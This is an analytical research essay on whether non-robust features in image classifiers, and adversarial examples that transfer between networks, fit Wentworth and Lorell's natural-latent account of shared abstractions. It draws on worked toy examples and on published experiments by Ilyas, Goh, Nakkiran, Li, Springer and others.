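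These theorems give some support to the redundancy reading. If a feature exists in only one part of an image, a mind whose latents don't contain it could make the same predictions as the network, so there would be no guarantee that people share the feature. But this support depends on the shared features existing in only one part of an image, which still has to be shown.

### A label that is redundant and easy to flip

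Non-robust features can be redundant, even though both properties seem to be about how fragile a feature is. An example with invented numbers, adapted from a statistical model that Tsipras and colleagues published in 2019, shows this.

Suppose an image has a label $Y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and 10,000 coordinates, which one can think of as pixels:

$$X_i = 0.05\,Y + Z_i,$$

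where the $Z_i$ are independent random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each coordinate tilts very slightly towards the label. Someone who guesses the label from the sign of one coordinate will be right about 52% of the time.

We can divide the coordinates into two halves of 5,000 each. Within a half, the tilts add up to 250 in the direction of the label, while the noise partly cancels out and has a standard deviation of only about 71. The sign of the total therefore gives the right label about 99.98% of the time. Given either half, the average uncertainty about the label is about 0.0009 bits, so the label is very nearly redundant. The label also mediates exactly between the halves because the noise is independent, so it is very nearly a natural latent over them.

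If the parts are smaller, the label is much less redundant:

| Coordinates in each part | Correct guesses from one part | Uncertainty left about the label | Bound for two such parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.998 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 69% | 0.84 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.21 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 5,000 | 99.98% | 0.0009 bits | 0.0017 bits |

The label contains only one bit, so a bound above 1 gives no information. For the two halves, the theorem guarantees that any latent explaining all the agreement between them also determines the label almost completely. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks because their proven error bound grows with the number of parts. With 1,000 rolls of a die, they note, treating each roll as a part gives a poor bound, so it is better to compare the first 500 rolls with the second 500.

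A classifier that adds up all 10,000 coordinates mislabels about three images in ten million. If an adversary can shift every coordinate by up to 0.1, a tenth of the noise, it can change the average tilt from 0.05 toward the correct label to 0.05 away from it. The classifier then gives the wrong label as reliably as it used to give the right one. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the sum has a usefulness of 0.98 on untouched images and −0.98 under attack, so it is a non-robust feature. Either half of an untouched image is still enough to recover the label.

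In another dataset, the label might affect only one coordinate, which averages $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the other 9,999 are pure noise. That coordinate predicts the label as well as the total did, and the same adversary can flip it as easily, so its usefulness is again 0.98 on untouched images and −0.98 under attack. But seeing only the half of the image without that coordinate leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the label, so the label isn't redundant.

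Wentworth's resampling procedure separates the two datasets in the same way. If one redraws a coordinate in the first dataset, the other 9,999 still imply the label, so the new value is drawn with the same bias as the old one, and the label would remain recoverable for very many rounds. In the second dataset, the label would be lost as soon as the procedure redrew the one coordinate that depends on it.

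A feature can also be robust without being redundant. If the single coordinate averaged $+5$ or $-5$ with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.1 would barely matter, but the other half of the image would still contain no information about the label. A large mark printed in one corner of a photograph would likewise be robust but not redundant.

Redundancy can still make a feature harder to attack if the adversary's change is limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Flipping the single faint coordinate takes a change of size 0.1, while the attack on all 10,000 takes a change of size 10. Under a limit of 1, the total would keep a usefulness of about 0.78 and so count as robust, while the single coordinate would not. The relation between redundancy and robustness therefore depends on which changes the researcher allows, and knowing that a feature is non-robust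 isn't enough to tell whether it is redundant.

### Two mathematical accounts of non-robust features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among weighted sums of pixels, where the effect of an attack has a simple formula. For a feature with weights $a$ and an adversary with budget $\epsilon$, the usefulness under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

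The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, the numerator is how far the adversary can push the weighted sum, and the denominator is how much the sum varies across ordinary images. A feature is fragile if the adversary can easily move it by more than it naturally varies.

Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. His features were the main patterns of variation in the data, from broad differences in light and dark to fine detail. The fine patterns were less robust than the broad ones, but also less useful. He found no single pattern that was both clearly useful and non-robust.

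Goh constructed such features by combining patterns. In one construction, he took all the patterns below a robustness threshold, gave each the sign that agreed with the label, and added them up. None of them predicted much alone, but the sum did. Goh considers this the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and it works the same way as the 10,000 coordinates. His other construction adds a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one, which is the unintended case that Ilyas and colleagues conceded.

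If real non-robust features resemble the sum of many weak patterns, they could well be redundant. Goh's plots don't settle this, because each of his patterns assigns weights to the whole picture. Half the picture could be enough to recover one feature but not another, even if the two are equally useful and robust.

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) use "redundancy" to mean information beyond the minimum needed to predict the label, which is nearly the opposite of what Wentworth means. Their argument that adversarial examples can exist only if a model's features contain redundancy therefore only seems to contradict the redundancy reading.

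Their toy case is a small network that has to determine whether two bits are equal and also receives a third, irrelevant bit. The network gets all eight possible inputs right when it gives the third bit no weight, and gets four or six wrong with every other setting of the weights they tried. The third bit is redundant in their sense because the network could do without it, but not in Wentworth's sense, because it can't be worked out from the other two bits.

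Even in the paper's own sense, the argument doesn't fit the example with 10,000 coordinates. The sum of the coordinates contains exactly the information needed to calculate the odds of each label, yet the adversary can flip its sign. The theorem must therefore rely on a further assumption, presumably that a small change to an image never changes what the image implies about its label. That is reasonable for human observers, but non-robust features are useful because small differences in an image do carry information about its label.

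Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn to discard the same irrelevant information, so an input that overloads one network will probably overload another. If so, we can learn little about abstractions from the shared weakness. But their explanation doesn't account for why the patterns attackers exploit predict the correct label on new photographs.

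### How to measure redundancy in photographs

Researchers could test the redundancy reading by covering half of each photograph, training a network to recover the label from the non-robust features in the visible half, and then doing the same with the other half. The label is redundant with respect to these features if both networks succeed and usually agree, but not if each succeeds only when a particular region is visible. The networks would need to be trained on half-photographs from the start, because one trained only on whole photographs might fail just because half-photographs differ from its training data.

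Masking and cropping can test how many parts of an image contain a feature, because they remove some parts and leave the rest intact. Blurring and compression remove fine detail from every part, so they test how fine the feature is. If the two-halves label depended on fine patterns of light and dark pixels, it might well not survive blurring, although half the image would still be enough to recover it.

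There is some indirect evidence that non-robust features are numerous. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) cites Li and Li's (2025) finding that non-robust features have weaker signals than robust ones but are denser across the feature space, which is roughly what one would expect if networks combine many faint cues. But many such features could depend on the same small region of the image, so counting them is not a substitute for the test with halves.

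Even with a measurement, researchers would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much, because hardly anything in real data satisfies the conditions exactly. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from June 2026, gives the example of two observers who each see one copy of a coin toss. If the copies always match, each observer can work out the shared result with certainty. If one copy is replaced by a fresh toss 1% of the time, the observers still share about 0.955 bits of statistical information, but neither can extract anything guaranteed to match what the other has.

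The errors also have a minimum size for some quantities. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates this minimum for two noisy views that follow bell curves. If the views are nearly identical and a latent explains all the agreement between them, each view alone lacks about half a bit of information about the latent that the other would supply. Leaving some of the agreement unexplained reduces the error, but according to the June post, the best balance still leaves about a fifth of a bit.

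Something similar happens with the bias of a die, one of Wentworth and Lorell's own examples. If Alice and Bob each have an equally long run of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her about half a bit of information however long the runs are. A two-valued label can avoid this problem, as in the two-halves example, but a continuous quantity such as the strength of a texture can't. A defender of the hypothesis therefore can't dismiss a non-robust feature just because it fails the exact conditions or leaves half a bit of error. They would have to show that it does clearly worse than ordinary quantities that everyone accepts as natural.

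The mediation condition doesn't help much in excluding non-robust features either. The two halves of a real photograph of a dog share lighting, background and coat colour, so neither the label nor a faint texture explains all their agreement. Similarly, a bicycle's colour doesn't explain all the agreement between patches of its photograph, since the patches also share lighting. If a feature had to explain all the agreement by itself, many human concepts would be excluded too.

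### Which parts to compare

The result of such a test also depends on how one divides the observations. Wentworth and Lorell assume that their agents can agree on some division, and they usually picture parts separated in space or time. The theorems don't require such separation or specify which division is right.

Even within one image, redundancy depends on what counts as a part. The two-halves label is almost perfectly redundant across the two halves but hardly redundant at all across single pixels. Ordinary human concepts would also fail the test with single pixels, since no single pixel shows a dog. The redundancy reading therefore needs a division into parts under which human concepts pass and the shared features fail.

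If the parts are sets of photographs, nearly every useful feature qualifies as a natural latent in one sense. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes dividing the world's dogs into random sets of 1,000 or 10,000. Each set is large enough to give a decent estimate of the general properties of dogs, so those properties are approximately a natural latent over the sets. The same is true of the tendency of dog photographs to contain a certain faint texture. If the texture has a usefulness of 0.3, as in the first section's example, 10,000 labelled photographs are enough to estimate that figure to within about 0.01, and a second set of 10,000 would give nearly the same estimate.

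Any feature that predicts labels reliably on new photographs, as the non-robust features do, would be redundant across photographs. So would a watermark that one agency prints in the corner of its dog photographs. A patch from elsewhere in a photograph contains no trace of the watermark, but any large sample of the collection shows that the agency uses one. Redundancy across photographs is therefore not enough to show that a feature belongs to dogs rather than to a dataset.

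Robert Adragna raises the related problem that any dataset seems to contain a massive number of natural latents. In a collection of dogs, for example, there is a latent for what all the dogs have in common, but also one for what each subset has in common, such as the dogs with three legs and grey fur. He asks which of these latents we should expect an advanced AI system to learn. A defender could reply that a latent spread over more of the world is more likely to matter to any particular mind. But then one needs to know how far a latent's information extends, as well as whether it meets the two conditions.

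A division into separate things in the world might suit this question better. For example, researchers could photograph the same dog with two different cameras and compare the strength of a feature in the two pictures. If the feature depends on the dog's coat, its strength in each picture should give a good estimate of its strength in the other. If it depends on how one camera processes images, it might appear in every patch of one photograph and nowhere in the other. It would then be redundant within that photograph but reveal the camera rather than the dog, so it would be an artifact for anyone trying to learn about dogs.

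### Cues and concepts

The theorems are about latents, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image. In the two-halves example, the feature is the total of the coordinates, and the latent is the label, which an observer infers from the total.

People and networks can share a latent without sharing any cues to it. If one observer sees only the left half of each image and another sees only the right half, neither can use the other's cues. But if both can still determine the label almost perfectly, it would be odd to say that one has a concept the other lacks.

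The same reasoning applies if one part is everything people can see in a photograph and the other is everything they miss. People can usually recognise a dog from the visible part. If networks can also recognise it from the imperceptible part alone, then either part is enough to recover the dog. On this division, useful imperceptible features are evidence that "dog" is redundant, as the hypothesis says human concepts are. The evidence is stronger when these features predict the label better.

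This defence is more promising than the redundancy reading, and it doesn't require the features to fail any condition. A cue could exist in a single pixel and still point to a concept that other parts of the image reveal. But the defence covers only features that networks use to infer things people already have concepts for.

A network might also track a feature as a latent in its own right. Suppose it tracks the strength of a certain coat texture and uses this to predict both the animal's breed and its health. The texture's strength would then be a latent, much like the colour of the bicycle, and it could be redundant over patches of the coat. If people had no concept of this texture, the case would fit the missing-concept reading, or the resolution reading if they could use the concept once an instrument had shown them the texture. To tell whether a network tracks a feature in this way,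 researchers would have to find out what else it predicts from the feature. A classifier that only outputs labels gives them little opportunity to do this.

### Whether people and networks observe the same things

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations over which the latent is natural. Each may have further observations that the other lacks, so they don't have to agree about everything.

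A person and a network may not agree about fine detail, because the person almost certainly has no accurate expectations about differences too small to notice. The theorems might apply if the observations were restricted to what both can see, but this would mostly remove the imperceptible features from the comparison. Keeping the exact pixel values would allow the features to be included, but the theorems' guarantee would no longer hold. Either way, the mathematics does not predict that people should share these features.

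Even when the two agents' predictions are close, their natural latents can be very different. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but each thinks there is about a one in $2^{50}$ chance that the other is right. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, a tiny amount compared with the length of the message. Yet for Alice the whole message is approximately a natural latent, while for Bob the approximate natural latent is empty.

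The post's proposed repair builds each agent's latent by resampling, which limits how far the two latents can differ. The limit becomes looser as the number of variables grows, so it would be weak for an image treated as thousands of separate pixels. One could also reply that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the channel and that the standard measure fails to show it. People and networks may differ less than that, but the fact that both label most photographs correctly doesn't show that they do.

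Agreement between two networks is easier to argue for, because networks that learn from the same photographs at least receive the same observations. But Wentworth and Lorell's agents model the observations themselves, whereas an image classifier learns only which labels go with which images. It doesn't need latents that explain why one half of a photograph resembles the other. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to most of the networks in which researchers have found shared non-robust features. A model that generates images would be a closer match.

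Redundancy affects how plausible the resolution reading is. Suppose that a viewer's eye adds an independent error to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 3, three times that of the noise already there. If only one faint coordinate depends on the label, the viewer will be correct about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. If all 10,000 depend on it, a viewer who adds them up with the right weights will still be correct about 94% of the time, because the errors largely cancel out. Low acuity is therefore a good explanation for why people miss a faint, isolated cue, but a weaker one for why they miss a cue that is present throughout the image. They may miss the second kind because they can't grasp patterns distributed over the whole picture, which Buckner suggests as an alternative. That would undermine the resolution reading, because sharper eyes would not be enough to make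 the cue perceptible.

### What follows if the features are not redundant

If the measurements favour the redundancy reading, and the shared features are found in only a few isolated places in each image, a defender could say that the features aren't natural abstractions. But that would mean many separately trained networks have converged on information that isn't redundant, which the redundant information claim was supposed to make unlikely.

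Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons why minds should converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest latent that explains the agreement between parts, so a system that has to predict some parts from others with limited capacity will tend to use it. It is also the largest latent recoverable from any part, so a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs will tend to track it. The first reason applies only weakly to image classifiers, since they don't predict one part of an image from another. The second may apply to some extent, because engineers often train classifiers on randomly cropped photographs, which should favour features that appear in many places. If networks trained this way still converged on isolated features, the second reason would look weaker.

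A defender could still reply that these networks are narrow and alike, but that reply doesn't depend on redundancy. Alternatively, the isolated features may only be cues. The networks might then still converge on the same concepts as people, and the features wouldn't count against 2a, which is about abstractions rather than everything a system uses to infer them.

The universality claim concerns what many minds learn, and 2a adds that this information is redundant. If very different systems also used these features as latents in their own right, the features would be shared but not redundant, making them exceptions to 2a. A defender could protect 2a by counting only redundant information as an abstraction, but 2a would then be true by definition, and the hypothesis would no longer explain why the systems agree. It would be more natural to give up the mathematical description and keep the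 claim that minds converge, but the defender could then no longer use redundancy to argue that these features never counted as abstractions.

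## Experiments on the features that separately trained networks share

The universality claim concerns a wide variety of cognitive systems, so agreement between systems is stronger evidence for it when they are less alike. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, are about as similar as two learners can be. Networks with different architectures are less alike, and networks trained for different purposes are less alike still. If non-robust features are natural abstractions, networks should share them despite all these differences. If only similar networks share them, the sharing probably depends on something those networks have in common, such as their training objective.

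### Learning from mislabelled photographs

The experiment that started this line of research dates from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to find out whether the faint patterns in adversarial examples help to classify ordinary photographs. They did the following:

1. They trained a standard classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, say of a cat, they picked another class, say deer.
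3. They changed the pixels slightly until the classifier labelled the picture a deer. A person would still see a cat.
4. They gave the altered picture the label "deer" and added it to a new training set.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the new set, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. If the alterations exploited only quirks of the original classifier, the new network would learn nothing about real deer from them.

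Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels in two ways. With random relabelling, a cat might be labelled a deer, a ship or anything else, so what a person sees in a picture barely predicts its label. With fixed relabelling, every cat is labelled a deer, every dog a frog, and so on. The visible content then predicts the label perfectly during training but predicts the wrong label in the test.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, Restricted ImageNet |
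|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad ones. The results for fixed relabelling are lower but more impressive, because a network could have fitted those training pictures with an easier rule, such as labelling anything that looks like a cat as a deer. It would then have labelled almost every test photograph wrongly. Instead, it often relied on the faint patterns.

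Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether shared features explain transfer. They used a ResNet-50, a common image network design, to make a set of pictures relabelled by a fixed rule, and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. One would expect this if an architecture is vulnerable to the extent that it picks up the same features as the ResNet-50.

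Five architectures are a small sample, and all five learned from labelled photographs. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 might also do well on both measures because of its design, which would make the agreement weaker evidence about the world. Ilyas and his co-authors make a much weaker claim than universality. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they say they never meant to claim that every model will learn these features, and that some may be learnable only by certain architectures.

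### Leaked features and private bugs

The new network might also have learned from robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack on a cat picture may add a faint but ordinary trace of a deer. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues illustrated this with a feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. Random relabelling breaks the link between the feature and the label. But if the attack shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each picture's new label, the two are correlated again, and their product averages 0.1. A network could learn the difference between cats and dogs from that correlation alone.

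To measure the leak, Goh took ten robust features from a simple classifier, one for each class in CIFAR-10, and trained a new classifier on the altered pictures using only these features. With random relabelling, it correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more. He compares it with a total of 88%, which Ilyas and colleagues report for Restricted ImageNet, but their figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The leak may therefore account for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests.

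With fixed relabelling, Goh's classifier was right only 6.8% of the time, worse than guessing. In the example, if every cat is relabelled as a dog and every dog as a cat, the attack can only reduce the feature from 1 to 0.9 on a picture of a cat, which now has the label "dog". The average product of feature and label is then $-0.9$, so a classifier that learns from this feature associates it with the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed relabelling partly for this reason, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 44% accuracy achieved with it.

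Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain nothing a new network can use. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained separately on the same photographs. He then tested these changes on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The table compares them with standard adversarial examples under two limits on the size of the change. All the networks used the same small ResNet architecture, and all the photographs came from CIFAR-10.

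| Limit and type of example | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | New network trained on relabelled examples: gives the true label | Same network: gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Per pixel, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Overall distance, standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall distance, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

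The last column shows how often the network learned what a person would have learned from the mislabelled pictures, such as to call cats deer. When trained on Nakkiran's examples, the network did this most of the time and learned almost nothing from the faint changes.

Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the result. It fits their account of transfer, because the changes that don't transfer are also the ones networks learn nothing from. When they added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the trend line.

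The table does, however, count against their claim that networks trained with fixed relabelling learn the faint patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's results with standard examples fit this claim under the overall limit (33.2% against 27.3%) but not under the per-pixel limit (23.7% against 40.4%). The size of the effect also varies. When Springer and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with fixed relabelling in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, their network reached 21.9%, half the original figure. Every repeat with standard examples did better than guessing, so the features exist, but how much a network relies on them depends on details of the set-up.

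Nakkiran also built an example in which a network is fragile even though the data contain no fragile pattern. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$, a simple rule could tell the two apart even if an adversary changed every pixel by 0.9. But when a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, an adversary could change its answer on almost every test picture by changing the pixels by 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped the training early, the network was robust. Fragility alone therefore doesn't show that a network has found a feature, let alone an abstraction.

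### Networks trained for other purposes

The networks in these experiments differ in their random starting points and sometimes in their architecture, but they all learned to match photographs with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li and colleagues compared this supervised training with three methods that don't use labels:

- Contrastive learning shows a network two altered versions of one photograph, for instance cropped or recoloured, and trains it to represent them similarly and other photographs differently.
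- Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that someone has added to a photograph.

Li and colleagues needed training pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They used another method from the 2019 paper, which starts with two unrelated photographs, say of a ship and a dog. The method changes the ship photograph's pixels until a trained network represents it internally in the same way as the dog photograph, then labels it "dog". The picture comes to look like a dog if the network was trained adversarially, which teaches it to resist attacks. With a standard network, the picture still looks like a ship, so the dog features that the network detects in it are mostly non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues had found that supervised networks could learn to classify ordinary photographs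 from either kind of picture.

Li and colleagues trained networks on both kinds with all four methods. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal representation, using the labels of the altered pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved after training on ordinary photographs, so a score of 1 would mean the altered pictures were as useful for training as ordinary ones.

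| Training method | Robust features, CIFAR-10 | Non-robust features, CIFAR-10 | Robust features, Tiny ImageNet | Non-robust features, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The robust features were useful to every method. Non-robust features were about as useful for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but much less useful for the other three methods, especially on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features.

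They also tried the reverse, extracting non-robust features from networks trained without labels. Features from a contrastive network let another contrastive network reach 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network reached only 18.7%, a diffusion model 13.7% and a masked model 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. The one exception to this pattern was that features from a masked model were almost as useful to a contrastive network (21.7%) as to another masked model (22.2%), though neither learned much from them.

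The training method also affected the transfer of adversarial examples much more than the architecture did. The examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same architecture.

There are some reasons to be careful with these results, but the other methods did learn something from the non-robust features, which scored between 0.307 and 0.512 on the scale in the table. On CIFAR-10, a method that gets at least half the photographs right after ordinary training would score at most 0.2 by guessing.

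The pictures are also unnatural in a way that matters more for training without labels. If a picture looks like a ship but contains faint dog patterns, a masked model will mostly learn about ships, since the ship accounts for nearly all of the pixels it has to fill in. A supervised network is trained to predict the label "dog", so it has to learn features that match that label. Methods that don't use labels might therefore ignore the faint patterns in these pictures even if they would learn them from ordinary photographs of dogs, where the faint and visible patterns belong to the same animal.

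Part of the failure to transfer may come from how Li and colleagues made the attacks. In one test, an attack based on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they removed the parts of the objective specific to contrastive training, the attack lowered accuracy to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at the labels lowered it to 0.8%. They accept that the divide between training methods isn't absolute.

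Even with these reservations, the results weaken the missing-concept reading. If the agreement is mostly among networks trained to match photographs with labels, it is weak evidence that they have found natural abstractions. The results also weaken the resolution reading, because a contrastive network receives the same pixel values as a supervised one. Low acuity therefore can't explain why the contrastive network gets so little from the supervised network's features. What a network is trained to do seems to matter at least as much as the sharpness of its input.

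The redundancy reading fares somewhat better, since it attributes the agreement to whatever helps to classify photographs. Masked image modelling is especially relevant to this reading because a model that fills in hidden patches from visible ones should learn information that several patches share, which is close to what the redundancy condition requires. The masked model had the lowest score on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if the features can't be recovered from separate parts of the picture. But a pattern could be present in every patch and still be so faint that leaving it out hardly increases the model's error. The low score is therefore only suggestive, and covering half of each picture would be a better test.

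The results also create a different problem for the hypothesis. If each training method produces non-robust features that are of little use to the others, then each kind of network relies on features specific to it, which subclaim 1a seems to rule out. A defender could answer that these features are cues or artifacts and that the abstractions are other features. The robust features give this answer some support, because they were useful to all four methods. On this view, the features people can see behave like natural abstractions, at least in these experiments.

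All of these networks are small by current standards, and none of them learned from images and text together. A model that connects images with text has yet another objective, so it may not share the non-robust features of a supervised classifier.

### Faint patterns that belong to visible ones

Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to meaningless patterns planted in the data. Two years earlier, Springer and colleagues took a more favourable view. They hypothesised that these features are typically entangled with robust ones, as the texture of a dog's nose is with the rest of the dog.

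Springer and colleagues looked for entangled features by training networks on relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks learned mainly from faint patterns. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features that a robust network uses. If the faint patterns were separate artifacts, the rebuilt pictures would lack them, and the networks would do no better than guessing. With fixed relabelling, the networks should do even worse, because any robust features they had learned would point to the wrong class.

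On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the networks trained with fixed relabelling were right on 22% to 24% of the rebuilt pictures, about twice the rate of guessing. On CIFAR-10 they were right on only 11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing. Networks trained with random relabelling did better, with 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on the nine classes, but leaked robust features may have helped them. The evidence for entanglement is fairly clear on the ImageNet classes and thin on CIFAR-10. Since the robust features pulled the fixed-relabelling networks towards the wrong answers, those networks' scores probably understate how common entangled features are.

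Entanglement is a reason to treat the features as cues to concepts people already have. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, helps a network recognise a dog. If most non-robust features are like this, the missing-concept reading is wrong about them. The resolution reading might be right about some, if people could learn something more from the texture once they could see it.

This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found. Their pictures put the texture of the dog's nose on the ship, separating it from the rest of the dog. A method that learns without labels might detect the texture only when it appears in its usual place. Researchers could check this by training a contrastive or masked network on ordinary photographs and testing whether its internal representation contains the features a supervised network relies on.

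Springer and colleagues also asked which features networks share most. They built one set of pictures to match the internal representation of a standard network and others to match networks with different degrees of robustness, then showed all the pictures to a separately trained standard network. On CIFAR-10, this network correctly classified 58.3% of the pictures that matched the other standard network and 79.9% of those that matched a slightly robust one. The researchers infer that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. One reason may be that an object such as a dog has many small parts that work equally well as cues, so two networks can easily come to rely on different ones.

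The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The pictures that match a standard network still look mostly like the unrelated photographs they started from, so the visible content makes the second network more likely to give wrong answers. In the pictures that match a robust network, more of the visible content supports the right answer.

But a test with attacks supports the same conclusion. Springer and colleagues used a standard network to make examples meant to produce a particular wrong label, and these largely failed to produce it in networks with other architectures. Examples made with a slightly robust network succeeded far more often. In Nakkiran's experiments, standard examples had produced the intended wrong label in up to 82.5% of cases, but those networks all had the same architecture. Networks with different architectures may be fooled by the same picture while disagreeing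 about what it shows, which is weaker evidence of a shared feature.

### Interference between crowded features

Recent work on superposition suggests that networks could also share weaknesses without sharing any non-robust feature of the data. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others, an effect researchers call interference.

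Suppose that feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, where every direction has length 1. When the network reads off feature $j$ from its internal state $h$, it gets

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true activation and the sum is interference. In ordinary photographs few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An adversary can make it large by slightly activating many features that overlap with feature $j$. If 40 such features each overlap with it by 0.05 and the adversary activates each by 0.5, they add $40\times0.5\times0.05=1$ to the reading. The network then responds as if feature $j$ were fully present, although nothing in the picture corresponds to it.

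Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features settled into opposite pairs. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition.

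Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so in such networks Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making a network more robust reduces its superposition. They compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training, using sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a network's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition, though the measure is indirect. In another test, a strong attack increased the number of active features in the last stage of the network from about 126 to 351, which is consistent with the idea that attacks work by activating many features at once. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't establish how much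 it contributes in real networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a similar idea to explain transfer. Their toy networks receive evidence for several classes and have to report which class has the most. The most effective small attack that turns class $j$ into class $k$ changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

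$$v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j).$$

Suppose that the directions for $j$ and $k$ overlap by 0.3, and that an unrelated class overlaps with $k$ by 0.4 and with $j$ by $-0.2$. The attack then raises the evidence for $k$ by 0.7 units, lowers the evidence for $j$ by 0.7 and raises the evidence for the unrelated class by 0.6. That last change would look arbitrary to an observer. Similarly, in a network that classified photographs, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the evidence for ship and lowered the evidence for horse.

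The formula depends only on the angles between the directions, so two networks that arrange their features at the same angles will have the same weaknesses, even if they store the features in different neurons. Stevinson and colleagues found that the training data can determine these angles, since features that often occur together tend to end up at angles where they interfere least. They trained toy networks from different random starting points and tested whether attacks designed for one network worked on the others. When the classes occurred independently, 5% of the attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% did, and when all the classes were correlated in a circular pattern, 98% did.

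These figures show that transfer is a poor measure of shared abstractions. The toy networks trained on independent classes all represented the same classes, yet hardly any attacks transferred between them. So when attacks fail to transfer between training methods, as in the work of Li and colleagues, the networks may still have the same features, arranged at different angles. In the circular case, nearly every attack transferred, although the data contained no fragile pattern that the networks could have learned. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the toy networks enough dimensions for every class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

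If real networks work this way, their shared weaknesses count in favour of the hypothesis. The networks would have converged on ordinary concepts, such as cars and ships, and on similar relations between them. The weaknesses would be a side effect of storing these concepts in too little space. This would undermine the missing-concept reading, because the weaknesses would involve no alien concept, and the resolution reading, because sharper eyesight would reveal nothing new.

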